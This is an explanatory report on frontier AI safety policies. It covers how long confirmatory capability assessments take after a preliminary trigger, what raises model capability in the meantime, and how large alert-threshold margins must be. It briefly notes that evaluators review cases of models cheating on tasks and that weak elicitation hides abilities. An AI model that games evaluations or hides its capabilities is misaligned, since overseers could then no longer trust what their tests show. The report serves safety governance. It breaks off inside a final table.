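# Capability growth between a preliminary AI trigger and the confirmatory assessment

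## Two-stage testing and the time between the stages

Large AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks without human guidance. Under their published safety policies, the results determine which protections a model needs before release and, for the most dangerous abilities, whether development may continue. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards.

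OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model's cyberattack capability as "High" if, for example, the model can automate an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-protected targets. The capability is "Critical" if, for example, the model can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them with no human involved. Both levels require safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

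Determining whether a model has reached a capability threshold is slow, so many developers do it in two stages. A preliminary trigger, which is a quick and sensitive check, shows when a closer look is needed. A confirmatory assessment then determines whether the model has reached the threshold or whether the developer can rule that out. The interval runs from the trigger until a decision based on the assessment takes effect, and it can last for months. During that time, training may continue, a stronger model may appear, and users may find better ways to use the old one, so the assessment may end up describing a system that is no longer in use.

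### Why a cheap test comes first

Developers test in two stages mainly because thorough tests take a lot of resources. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, automated tests such as sets of biology questions run fairly quickly but often give an incomplete picture. Stronger evidence comes from experts who try to misuse the model and from studies with human volunteers. In one design, biology novices attempt technical tasks relevant to engineering a pathogen, some with the model's help and some with only ordinary online resources, and researchers compare the two groups. The Forum calls such simulations extremely resource intensive and doubts that developers can run them for every model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the company now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training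 run, so there is also more to test.

A full assessment also needs elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. A model that fails a task when simply asked may succeed with a web browser, a memory, or several copies of itself dividing up the work. This surrounding software, called scaffolding, increases what the model can do without changing the model itself. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), evaluators may also train the model further on the ability being tested, and their effort should be on the scale that the relevant attackers could manage. OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

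Evaluators who hurry this work can miss things. Anthropic (2026) admits in the published history of its policy that some early evaluations left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate of capability to be low.

The preliminary trigger can be a test score. OpenAI runs automated evaluations with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Microsoft tests more general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use, using benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, which leaves room to measure improvement. However, a model could improve at one dangerous skill while its overall scores on general tests barely move. Microsoft intends to shift its screening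 toward the dangerous abilities themselves as the tests for them mature.

A trigger can also be a growth factor or a date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, used both. The growth factor was a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with algorithmic improvement. A model reached this trigger if its performance gain over the last fully assessed model was at least what a fourfold increase in training computation would have produced. The date trigger applied once six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it could not measure their effect more precisely.

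Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* provides for "early warning evaluations" that use the alert threshold to flag when a model may be close to a Critical Capability Level. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety margin. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* explained that time passes between rounds of evaluation, and the company wanted the warning to come before the model reached the level. Some models will therefore reach the alert threshold without reaching the Critical Capability Level. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for cyber capabilities, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page from a service that tracks companies' documents.

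Some developers no longer name two stages. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Someone must still judge whether a model is "significantly more capable", and that judgment acts as a trigger. There is also still a delay, because a Risk Report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication.

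### Five dates for one model

A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training begins with a very large run called pre-training. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Evaluators usually test a checkpoint because the model needs to stay the same throughout a long series of tests.

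Suppose that a company is training a model called Heron. The model and its dates are invented.

| Date | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The developer saves a checkpoint | – |
| March 9 | The checkpoint's score on quick tests passes the alert threshold, and the trigger fires | 1 week |
| April 6 | The confirmatory assessment ends | 4 weeks |
| April 13 | The company's leaders decide that Heron needs stronger safeguards | 1 week |
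| May 11 | The safeguards are in force | 4 weeks |

The first gap, from March 2 to March 9, falls before the interval begins. It is short because the company tested the checkpoint soon after saving it. Microsoft runs its quick tests during and after pre-training, after post-training, and before deployment, and at least every six months for models that its framework covers. Capability growth between two rounds of testing isn't detected until the second round, so a late trigger leaves less of the safety margin for the assessment that follows.

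The assessment takes up the four weeks to April 6. Anthropic's 2025 policy divided this stage into four tasks. Evaluators had to map the most likely and consequential ways someone could do harm with the model, run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills, and show that researchers with realistic resources could not draw those skills out. They also had to forecast, informally, how much further training and better elicitation would raise the scores before the next full round.

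The findings of a finished assessment still have to reach the people who can act on them. At Anthropic, they went into a report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and those two decided. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes the recommendation. After seeing the automated results, the group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" with outside experts or laboratory studies. The second stage is therefore optional at OpenAI, and a decision can follow the trigger almost directly if the automated results convince the group.

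Engineers spend the last four weeks building and checking the protections. Starting early can shorten this gap. OpenAI begins work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, so some of this work overlaps with the testing.

Heron's interval lasted nine weeks, from March 9 to May 11. The assessment took four of those weeks, so giving only its length leaves out more than half of the interval. Published targets can also leave out part of the interval. Anthropic wanted testing and the decision to finish "ideally" within about a month of the trigger. For Heron, that target would apply to the period from March 9 to April 13 and exclude the four weeks spent on safeguards.

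### What grows and what stays the same

The March 2 checkpoint does not improve during those nine weeks, because its weights are fixed. If the evaluators run it again on May 11 with the same prompts, tools and settings, it will do about as well as it did in March, apart from the randomness in its answers. The growth is in later models and in what people can do with the checkpoint.

Heron's developer may well keep training during the assessment. By April 13 it could have a checkpoint with six more weeks of post-training, and perhaps an early version of the next model. The version it eventually releases is likely to be one of these. Some developers try to account for such changes by assessing a nearby checkpoint in full, then using automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay within acceptable bounds. The Frontier Model Forum considers these techniques not yet reliable, and reports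 that developers make conservative estimates of how much a model may change between checkpoints.

The system around the frozen checkpoint can improve too. With better scaffolding, or a way of prompting that nobody had tried in March, the same weights can complete a task that they failed before. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later, and suggests that developers might treat results as valid only for a limited time. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. That is sensible, because a higher score in May could mean that the tools improved or that the evaluators missed an existing ability in March, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

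Fine-tuning by outsiders falls between these cases. A customer, or someone who has stolen the weights, can train the March checkpoint further. This leaves the original unchanged and produces a new checkpoint, in effect a successor that the developer did not make. If the weights were stolen, the developer will probably never get to test the new checkpoint. Anthropic meant its assessments to leave a safety margin for fine-tuning by both customers and thieves in the months after testing, but conceded that the effect was very difficult to estimate.

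The distinction matters because different measures limit different kinds of growth. Halting training prevents the developer from producing successor models, but users can still build scaffolding around a model they already have. Tighter access limits what outsiders can do with the March checkpoint but doesn't affect the next training run. A company that says it has "frozen" a model has therefore addressed only part of the problem.

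### Two ways to be wrong

While the assessment runs, the company does not know whether the alarm is true, and it can err in either direction.

The company can err by acting on an alarm that proves false. If it restricts Heron on March 9 and learns in April that the model was well below the threshold, it will have delayed a useful product, assigned engineers to work on protections the model did not need, and perhaps turned away customers with legitimate work. It can also err by waiting when the alarm is true. Heron then spends nine weeks with dangerous abilities under ordinary protection, and by the time the new safeguards are in force, a stronger successor may need more than they provide.

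The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models on to further assessment, since missing a harmful ability has greater consequences than running additional tests. This is a convincing argument for more testing, which is the least disruptive response to a preliminary trigger. Holding back a release or stopping a training run is far more disruptive, and doing either on preliminary evidence alone needs a separate argument.

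Extra testing has a downside when the preliminary trigger fires too often. Anthropic first required a full round of testing every three months, but moved to six after finding that the shorter cycle pushed its teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones. A rushed assessment can miss a capability that a slower one would find, and so wrongly clear the model. Speeding up the confirmatory assessment leaves less time for capabilities to grow, but it also makes the result less reliable.

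Waiting does not always bring an answer, either. Anthropic (2026) described this problem in biology when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a physical laboratory to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

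In cases like this, a developer can make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as over the threshold because the developer cannot rule out a crossing. Anthropic's 2025 policy required this if evaluators could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. OpenAI faced the same kind of uncertainty in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that preliminary tests of the unreleased model Astra left the company unable to rule out Critical cyber capability.

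## What makes a system more capable before the results arrive

The sources of capability growth between the preliminary trigger and the confirmatory assessment differ in who controls them, how fast they act, and whether they stop when the developer stops training.

| Source of growth | Who controls it | How fast it acts | Does halting training stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | The developer | Over weeks and months, with shrinking returns | Yes |
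| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | The developer | Over days and weeks, sometimes as a jump | Yes, if the halt covers post-training |
| More computation at the time of use | Whoever runs the model, within any limits the developer sets | At once | No |
| Scaffolding and tools | The developer, customers and anyone else with access | As soon as someone has written the software | No |
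| Fine-tuning by customers or thieves | Customers through the developer's service, thieves on their own machines | Over days and weeks | No, though the developer can close its fine-tuning service |

### Continued pre-training

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. More pre-training tends to improve the model at most tasks, but each extra day adds less as the run goes on. Suppose a run uses the same computing power every day and continues during a 30-day assessment of a checkpoint from day *t*. By the end of the assessment, the run's total computation will have grown by a factor of (*t* + 30)/*t*. That factor is 3 for a checkpoint from day 15, 1.5 for one from day 60, and 1.25 for one from day 120.

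These factors assume constant computing power. If the developer doubles the number of machines on day 60, the next 30 days add as much computation as the first 60 did, and the factor is 2 instead of 1.5.

The factor by which training computation grows matters more than the number of days, because each doubling adds about the same amount of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. It estimated the effect of extra computation by comparing small and large models within three generations of Meta's Llama family. On its scale, tripling the computation adds about 0.18 units, and multiplying it by 1.5 adds about 0.07. The best models in the industry were gaining about 0.55 units a year. The 30 days after day 15 therefore add about as much ability as four months of progress at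 the industry's 2025 pace, and the 30 days after day 60 add about as much as six weeks. This conversion is rough because the estimates come from finished models, not checkpoints from the middle of a run.

Developers track pre-training through the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Kaplan also points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next. A developer watching only the loss could therefore miss a large gain in ability from that later training.

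### Why post-training can bring a jump

Developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures in late 2026 that show how much a model's capability can grow after pre-training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, compares them with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4o scored 127 with a loss of about 0.904. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 142.5 with almost the same loss, and o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 is roughly three-quarters of the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public version of the index.

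Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, yet their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5 between June 2024 and February 2025. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better model either. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

One reason for such jumps is that each new training stage starts with no computation spent on it. After 15 days of reinforcement learning, another 30 days at the same rate will triple the computation spent on that stage, even if pre-training took months. Reinforcement learning can also concentrate on a few skills. It works especially well where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Many hacking exercises can also be checked this way, because a program can confirm that the model has obtained a hidden piece of data.

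Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, looked for acceleration in four measures of progress in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and tested how well they predicted later results. For three measures, two separate straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It is a set of machine-learning problems that allows five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools.

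Reinforcement learning is probably only part of the explanation for the jump. Epoch AI notes that developers also began letting models use much more computation per answer at about the same time. The two changes probably depend on each other, since a model gains little from long reasoning until training has taught it to reason well.

Capability can also jump between two checkpoints of one model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then received a newer checkpoint. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint completed a simulated network attack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is good evidence that results from one checkpoint can be out of date by the next, since anyone who relied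 on the first results would have concluded that the model could not complete this attack. AISI does not explain what Anthropic had changed, so the result is only weak evidence about what causes such jumps.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers had little way to compare improvements made after pre-training until 2023. A better prompt might raise a mathematics score by ten points while a web browser raised a general-knowledge score by five, and nobody could say which mattered more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

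1. Measure the performance of a model trained efficiently with an amount of computation *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same *C*, with the technique.
3. Estimate the computation *C′* that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher performance.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

If the technique works as well as a fivefold increase in training computation, the gain is 5.

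Davidson and colleagues applied the method only to other researchers' published results, and often they could calculate only a lower bound on the gain. For instance, Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the gain from the tools was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold.

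| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding that gives copies of a model separate sub-tasks and a memory | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
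| Generating 100 solutions and having a second model choose one | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Filtering thousands of candidate programs before submitting a few | About 6 on a coding benchmark | About 0.45% | Less than doubled |

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5. But a model with a gain of 20 from tools is not equivalent to one trained with 20 times the computation, because extra training helps with nearly everything, while a tool helps with particular tasks, as a calculator does with arithmetic. Fine-tuning on examples of people following instructions was the most extreme case, with a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of following instructions and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates together indicated the typical size of the benefit.

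The study's numbers are also old. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before release, so a user who adds those techniques today should expect much smaller gains. The study is still useful for its method and for its finding that inexpensive changes can improve performance on a particular task as much as training with several times the original computation.

### More computation at the time of use

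A model with fixed weights does better when it can reason for longer, take more steps or try several solutions. Whoever runs the model decides how much computation to allow, and the effect is immediate. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, a July 2026 study, allows agents that operate a computer 15, 50 or 100 steps and shows them up to eight earlier screenshots of their work. Each extra screenshot adds tokens, the small units in which models process text and images, which raises the cost of running the agent.

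AISI has measured how a model's token budget affects its hacking ability. Its basic cyber tests cover skills such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, and six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI limits a model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks on every attempt within that limit. When the limit was removed, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

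The limit of 2.5 million tokens is low by current standards. AISI allows up to 100 million when it tests attacks on whole simulated networks, and it expects performance to keep improving beyond that. Recent models benefit most from the extra tokens. A budget large enough to reveal most of an older model's ability may therefore miss more of a newer model's, and an attacker with more money could discover abilities the evaluators missed.

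These experiments cannot show how large the full gain is. Without the limit, models succeed so often on the basic tests that AISI can no longer calculate a meaningful score. The network attacks leave more room for improvement, but the networks are small and have no defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside.

### Scaffolding and tools

Scaffolding software can give a model a memory or extra copies of itself, and it can also run the code the model writes and return the error messages. Anyone with access to the model can build this software, including people the developer has never heard of.

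The best recent comparison comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used SWE-bench, a common software-engineering benchmark, to compare the strongest model at each date in a basic scaffold with the strongest agent that combined a leading model and the best scaffold from outside developers. The difference was largest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The newest model in a basic scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation, so an assessment that used only a basic scaffold could have understated a model's capability by more than a generation of progress.

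By late 2025 the gap between the two lines was narrowing. This may be because stronger models need less help, but AISI could not rule out that the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference, or that builders had not yet had time to adapt their scaffolds to the newest models. The last possibility is the most troubling for a confirmatory assessment, because the improvement would arrive after the evaluators have finished.

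The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of scaffolding. An elaborate scaffold usually makes the model do more computation, as the 80-fold cost of the sub-task scaffold in the 2023 survey shows, so some of the apparent benefit of better software comes from the extra computation.

Evaluators have to settle on a scaffold before the main runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR staff choose one on a small set of practice tasks, fix obvious failures, and then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. They also look for cases where the model cheated and have people review them. The process takes at least one to two weeks. A scaffold that appears after the first few days has no effect on the result, although users can adopt it at once.

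### Fine-tuning by customers and thieves

Fine-tuning costs so little compared with pre-training that many more people can do it. Davidson and colleagues found that it typically took less than 1% of the original training computation, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cited an estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. At that price, fine-tuning would usually cost under $500,000, and sometimes under $5,000. These figures exclude the cost of skilled staff and collecting good training examples.

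A customer who fine-tunes a model through the developer's service has to hand over the training data, so the developer can inspect it, test the resulting model or refuse the job. Someone who has stolen the weights can fine-tune the model without these checks, using only suitable machines and data.

How much danger this adds is less certain. The measured gains come mostly from harmless skills, such as answering factual questions with a web browser, so they are only indirect evidence of what a hostile group could teach a stolen model about breaking into networks or handling pathogens. The group would need examples of the dangerous skill, which may be hard to get.

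### Current rates of progress

Successor models can appear during the interval, so the pace of the whole field matters as well as the progress of one run. One common measure is algorithmic efficiency, or how much less training computation developers need each year to reach the same ability. Ho and colleagues estimated it with the equation

*A* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *A* is a model's ability, *F* is its training computation and *k* is the gain from extra computation. The remaining term, *b*, stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. From the Llama models they put *k* at 0.168. Among the best models in the industry, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so a developer could reach a given ability with about one-sixth of the computation a year later.

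The central estimates for individual Llama generations vary from 4-fold to 20-fold a year, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. The method also assumes that *k* is the same for small and large training runs. Sixfold a year is a reasonable central figure, but it is too uncertain to rely on alone.

Newer evidence from Anthropic supports the view that algorithms matter a great deal. According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. Kaplan says computation is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments and synthetic data need so much of it. However, the amount used in one training run has become a poor guide to what the resulting model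 can do.

Anthropic's unreleased models show how much capability can grow in a few months. 机器之心 gives index scores of 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 for internal models from August, September and November 2026. Anthropic's best released model scored 179.4. The 10.5-point rise in about three months is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An assessment that ran from August to November could have been entirely correct about the August model, even though that model was by then well behind the company's best.

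The decline in pre-training loss has accelerated even more sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed figures for 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same sample of the company's code. The models' log-perplexity, a form of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to 机器之心's report on the analysis, the capability index did not speed up as much. Evidently, loss can fall quickly without a matching rise in ability. Ability also rose from GPT-4o to o1 with almost no change in loss.

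Time horizons measure something closer to practical ability. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, though AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. For software tasks, AISI calculated from METR's data that horizons had doubled every 4.2 months, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

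The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times that METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less stable, and a consistent error as large as the normal difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Measurement error therefore matters more to a developer that uses a particular horizon as its alert threshold than to one that only tracks how fast horizons are growing.

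Both organizations are also running out of tasks that are long enough. The longest task in AISI's basic cyber tests takes an expert 12 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

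Older trends may now understate the pace of capability growth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

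### Why the rates cannot be multiplied

These figures cannot be meaningfully multiplied into one rate of growth. The sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is a saving in computation, while the time horizon's doubling every 4.7 months, also about sixfold a year, is an increase in the length of tasks. Their product, 36, doesn't measure growth in any one quantity. Better algorithms are also one reason models can complete longer tasks, so the product counts some of the same progress twice.

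A calculation for a single interval has a similar problem. For the run on day 60, 30 more days multiply computation by 1.5. At sixfold a year, algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.16 in the same month. If users also find a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the three factors multiply to 8.7. But a new algorithm will usually go into the next model, since the current run is already using an older method. The scaffold's gain applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. It may also vary with model size, as it did for step-by-step prompting, which helped larger models more.

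Multiplying training computation by algorithmic efficiency is more defensible, because both are in units of computation. This is the idea behind effective compute. But the two factors are not fully independent, because some improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A hypothetical new model design might save 10% of the computation in a small run but make a large run four times as efficient. Applying the benefit measured at one scale to the other would then give a badly wrong estimate. Davidson expects the error to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, because the size of their runs will not have changed much between measurements.

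Equal increases on the same measure can represent different amounts of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI ability has a version of this problem because, unlike degrees Celsius, its units don't stand for the same amount of change everywhere on the scale. A ten-point rise on an index shows that a model has improved, but not whether it can now break into a hardened network that it failed to break into a month earlier.

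## How much margin a trigger must leave

A preliminary trigger must fire early enough for the developer to finish the confirmatory assessment and install safeguards before its newest model reaches the capability threshold. The trigger must therefore be set below that threshold by at least the amount that capabilities grow in the meantime. This margin can be found with a short calculation, but some of the inputs are hard to measure.

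### Deriving the margin

Suppose a developer expresses both thresholds in effective compute by estimating how much a model would need to reach each level of ability. Growth in effective compute compounds, so the calculation is simplest on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The distance from 1 to 4, for example, is the same as from 10 to 40.

In the worst case, a quick test finds the model just below the alert threshold. No alarm sounds, and the model improves until the next quick test. That test sets off the alarm, but the developer's models go on improving while evaluators carry out the confirmatory assessment and engineers install the safeguards. The margin has to cover all of this time. It also needs an allowance for weak elicitation, because a test that misses part of a model's ability will set off the alarm late. On the logarithmic scale, the smallest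 safe margin is

ln *M* = (*p* + *c* + *s*) ln *G* + ln *u*

where ln is the natural logarithm and

- *M* is the safety margin, the capability threshold divided by the alert threshold. If *M* is 6, the alarm sounds at one-sixth of the effective compute that the capability threshold represents.
- *G* is the factor by which effective compute grows in a year.
- *p* is the time between quick tests, in years.
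- *c* is the time from the quick test to a decision based on the confirmatory assessment, in years.
- *s* is the further time needed to install safeguards, in years. Work that overlaps with the assessment does not count twice.
- *u* is the allowance for weak elicitation. If the tests make a model look as though it had half its real effective compute, *u* is 2.

Without logarithms, the same rule is *M* = *u* × *G*^(*p* + *c* + *s*). Some developers run quick tests each time effective compute has grown by a set factor *f*, rather than at set time intervals. For them, *f* replaces *G*^*p*, the growth during *p*, and the rule becomes *M* = *u* × *f* × *G*^(*c* + *s*).

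The allowance *u* is the hardest of these numbers to choose, because evaluators do not know what they have missed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. In their model, evaluators test for different levels of danger and estimate an AI system's level as the highest one it demonstrably reaches. By assumption, a system always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of missing that a system has crossed a threshold is e^(−*rd*), where *r* is the sensitivity of the tests and *d* is how far the system has gone past the threshold.

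When this formula is applied to the logarithm of effective compute, the allowance *u* has to be roughly the cube of the average shortfall to give a 95% chance that the alarm sounds in time. A twofold allowance is enough if tests make models look 1.26 times weaker on average than they are, but a twofold average shortfall requires an allowance of about eightfold. These figures are only illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the sensitivity of real tests is usually difficult. Still, an allowance equal to the average error would be too small, since the error will often be larger than average.

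### How long the steps take

The Frontier Model Forum gave typical durations for two kinds of testing in April 2025. Comparing a new model with earlier ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, takes days. For a model near a threshold, testing the specific skills whose absence experts consider an obstacle to serious harm takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. This second kind takes longer if the first findings require deeper investigation, more experts or a simulation of a whole attack.

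Outside evaluators often have about as little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects testing periods from reports by developers and evaluators. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table gives a selection. SecureBio, in the last row, tests models for biological risks.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing period |
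|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These periods show how long testing lasted, but a thorough assessment may take longer. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. miclchen also quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most risks and test methods. Most of the periods in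 the table are much shorter.

An assessment can take longer when it does not have to fit a release date. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), evaluators worked from February 16 to March 16 to study the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time. The month-long target in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which covered both testing and the decision, therefore seems realistic for a serious assessment but leaves little room for surprises. Independent review can add more time. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving them.

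There is less evidence on how long safeguards take to install. In October 2024, Anthropic described the stronger protections its teams were already building, including programs that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of past use, and procedures for closing newly discovered loopholes. Seven months later, its policy still placed all its models under the weaker standard, so Anthropic had at least seven months to build these protections before any model officially needed them. A developer that starts only when the trigger is reached may need much longer than a month. A small value for *s* is reasonable only if most of the safeguards already exist.

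### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs quick tests at every fourfold gain in effective compute. Confirmation takes one month and installing safeguards takes another, so *c* + *s* is one-sixth of a year. For now, assume the tests miss nothing, so *u* is 1.

An illustration in Anthropic's July 2026 policy provides two possible growth rates. In an ordinary year, training computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress doubles in speed, two years' growth takes place in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic uses these numbers to explain what "double the rate of progress" means, not to predict growth. Still, the ninefold rate isn't extreme, given the estimate that algorithmic efficiency alone has been improving about sixfold a year.

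If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows by a factor of 9^(1/6), or 1.44, in two months, so the margin has to be 4 × 1.44, or about 5.8-fold. If it grows 81-fold a year, the two-month factor is 2.08 and the margin has to be about 8.3-fold.

The needed margin rises by less than half even though the yearly growth factor is nine times as large, because tests tied to growth happen more often when growth is faster. A fourfold gain takes about 7.6 months at the slower rate and 3.8 months at the faster one. Tests on a fixed calendar don't adjust this way.

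| When the developer runs quick tests | Margin at 9-fold yearly growth | Margin at 81-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
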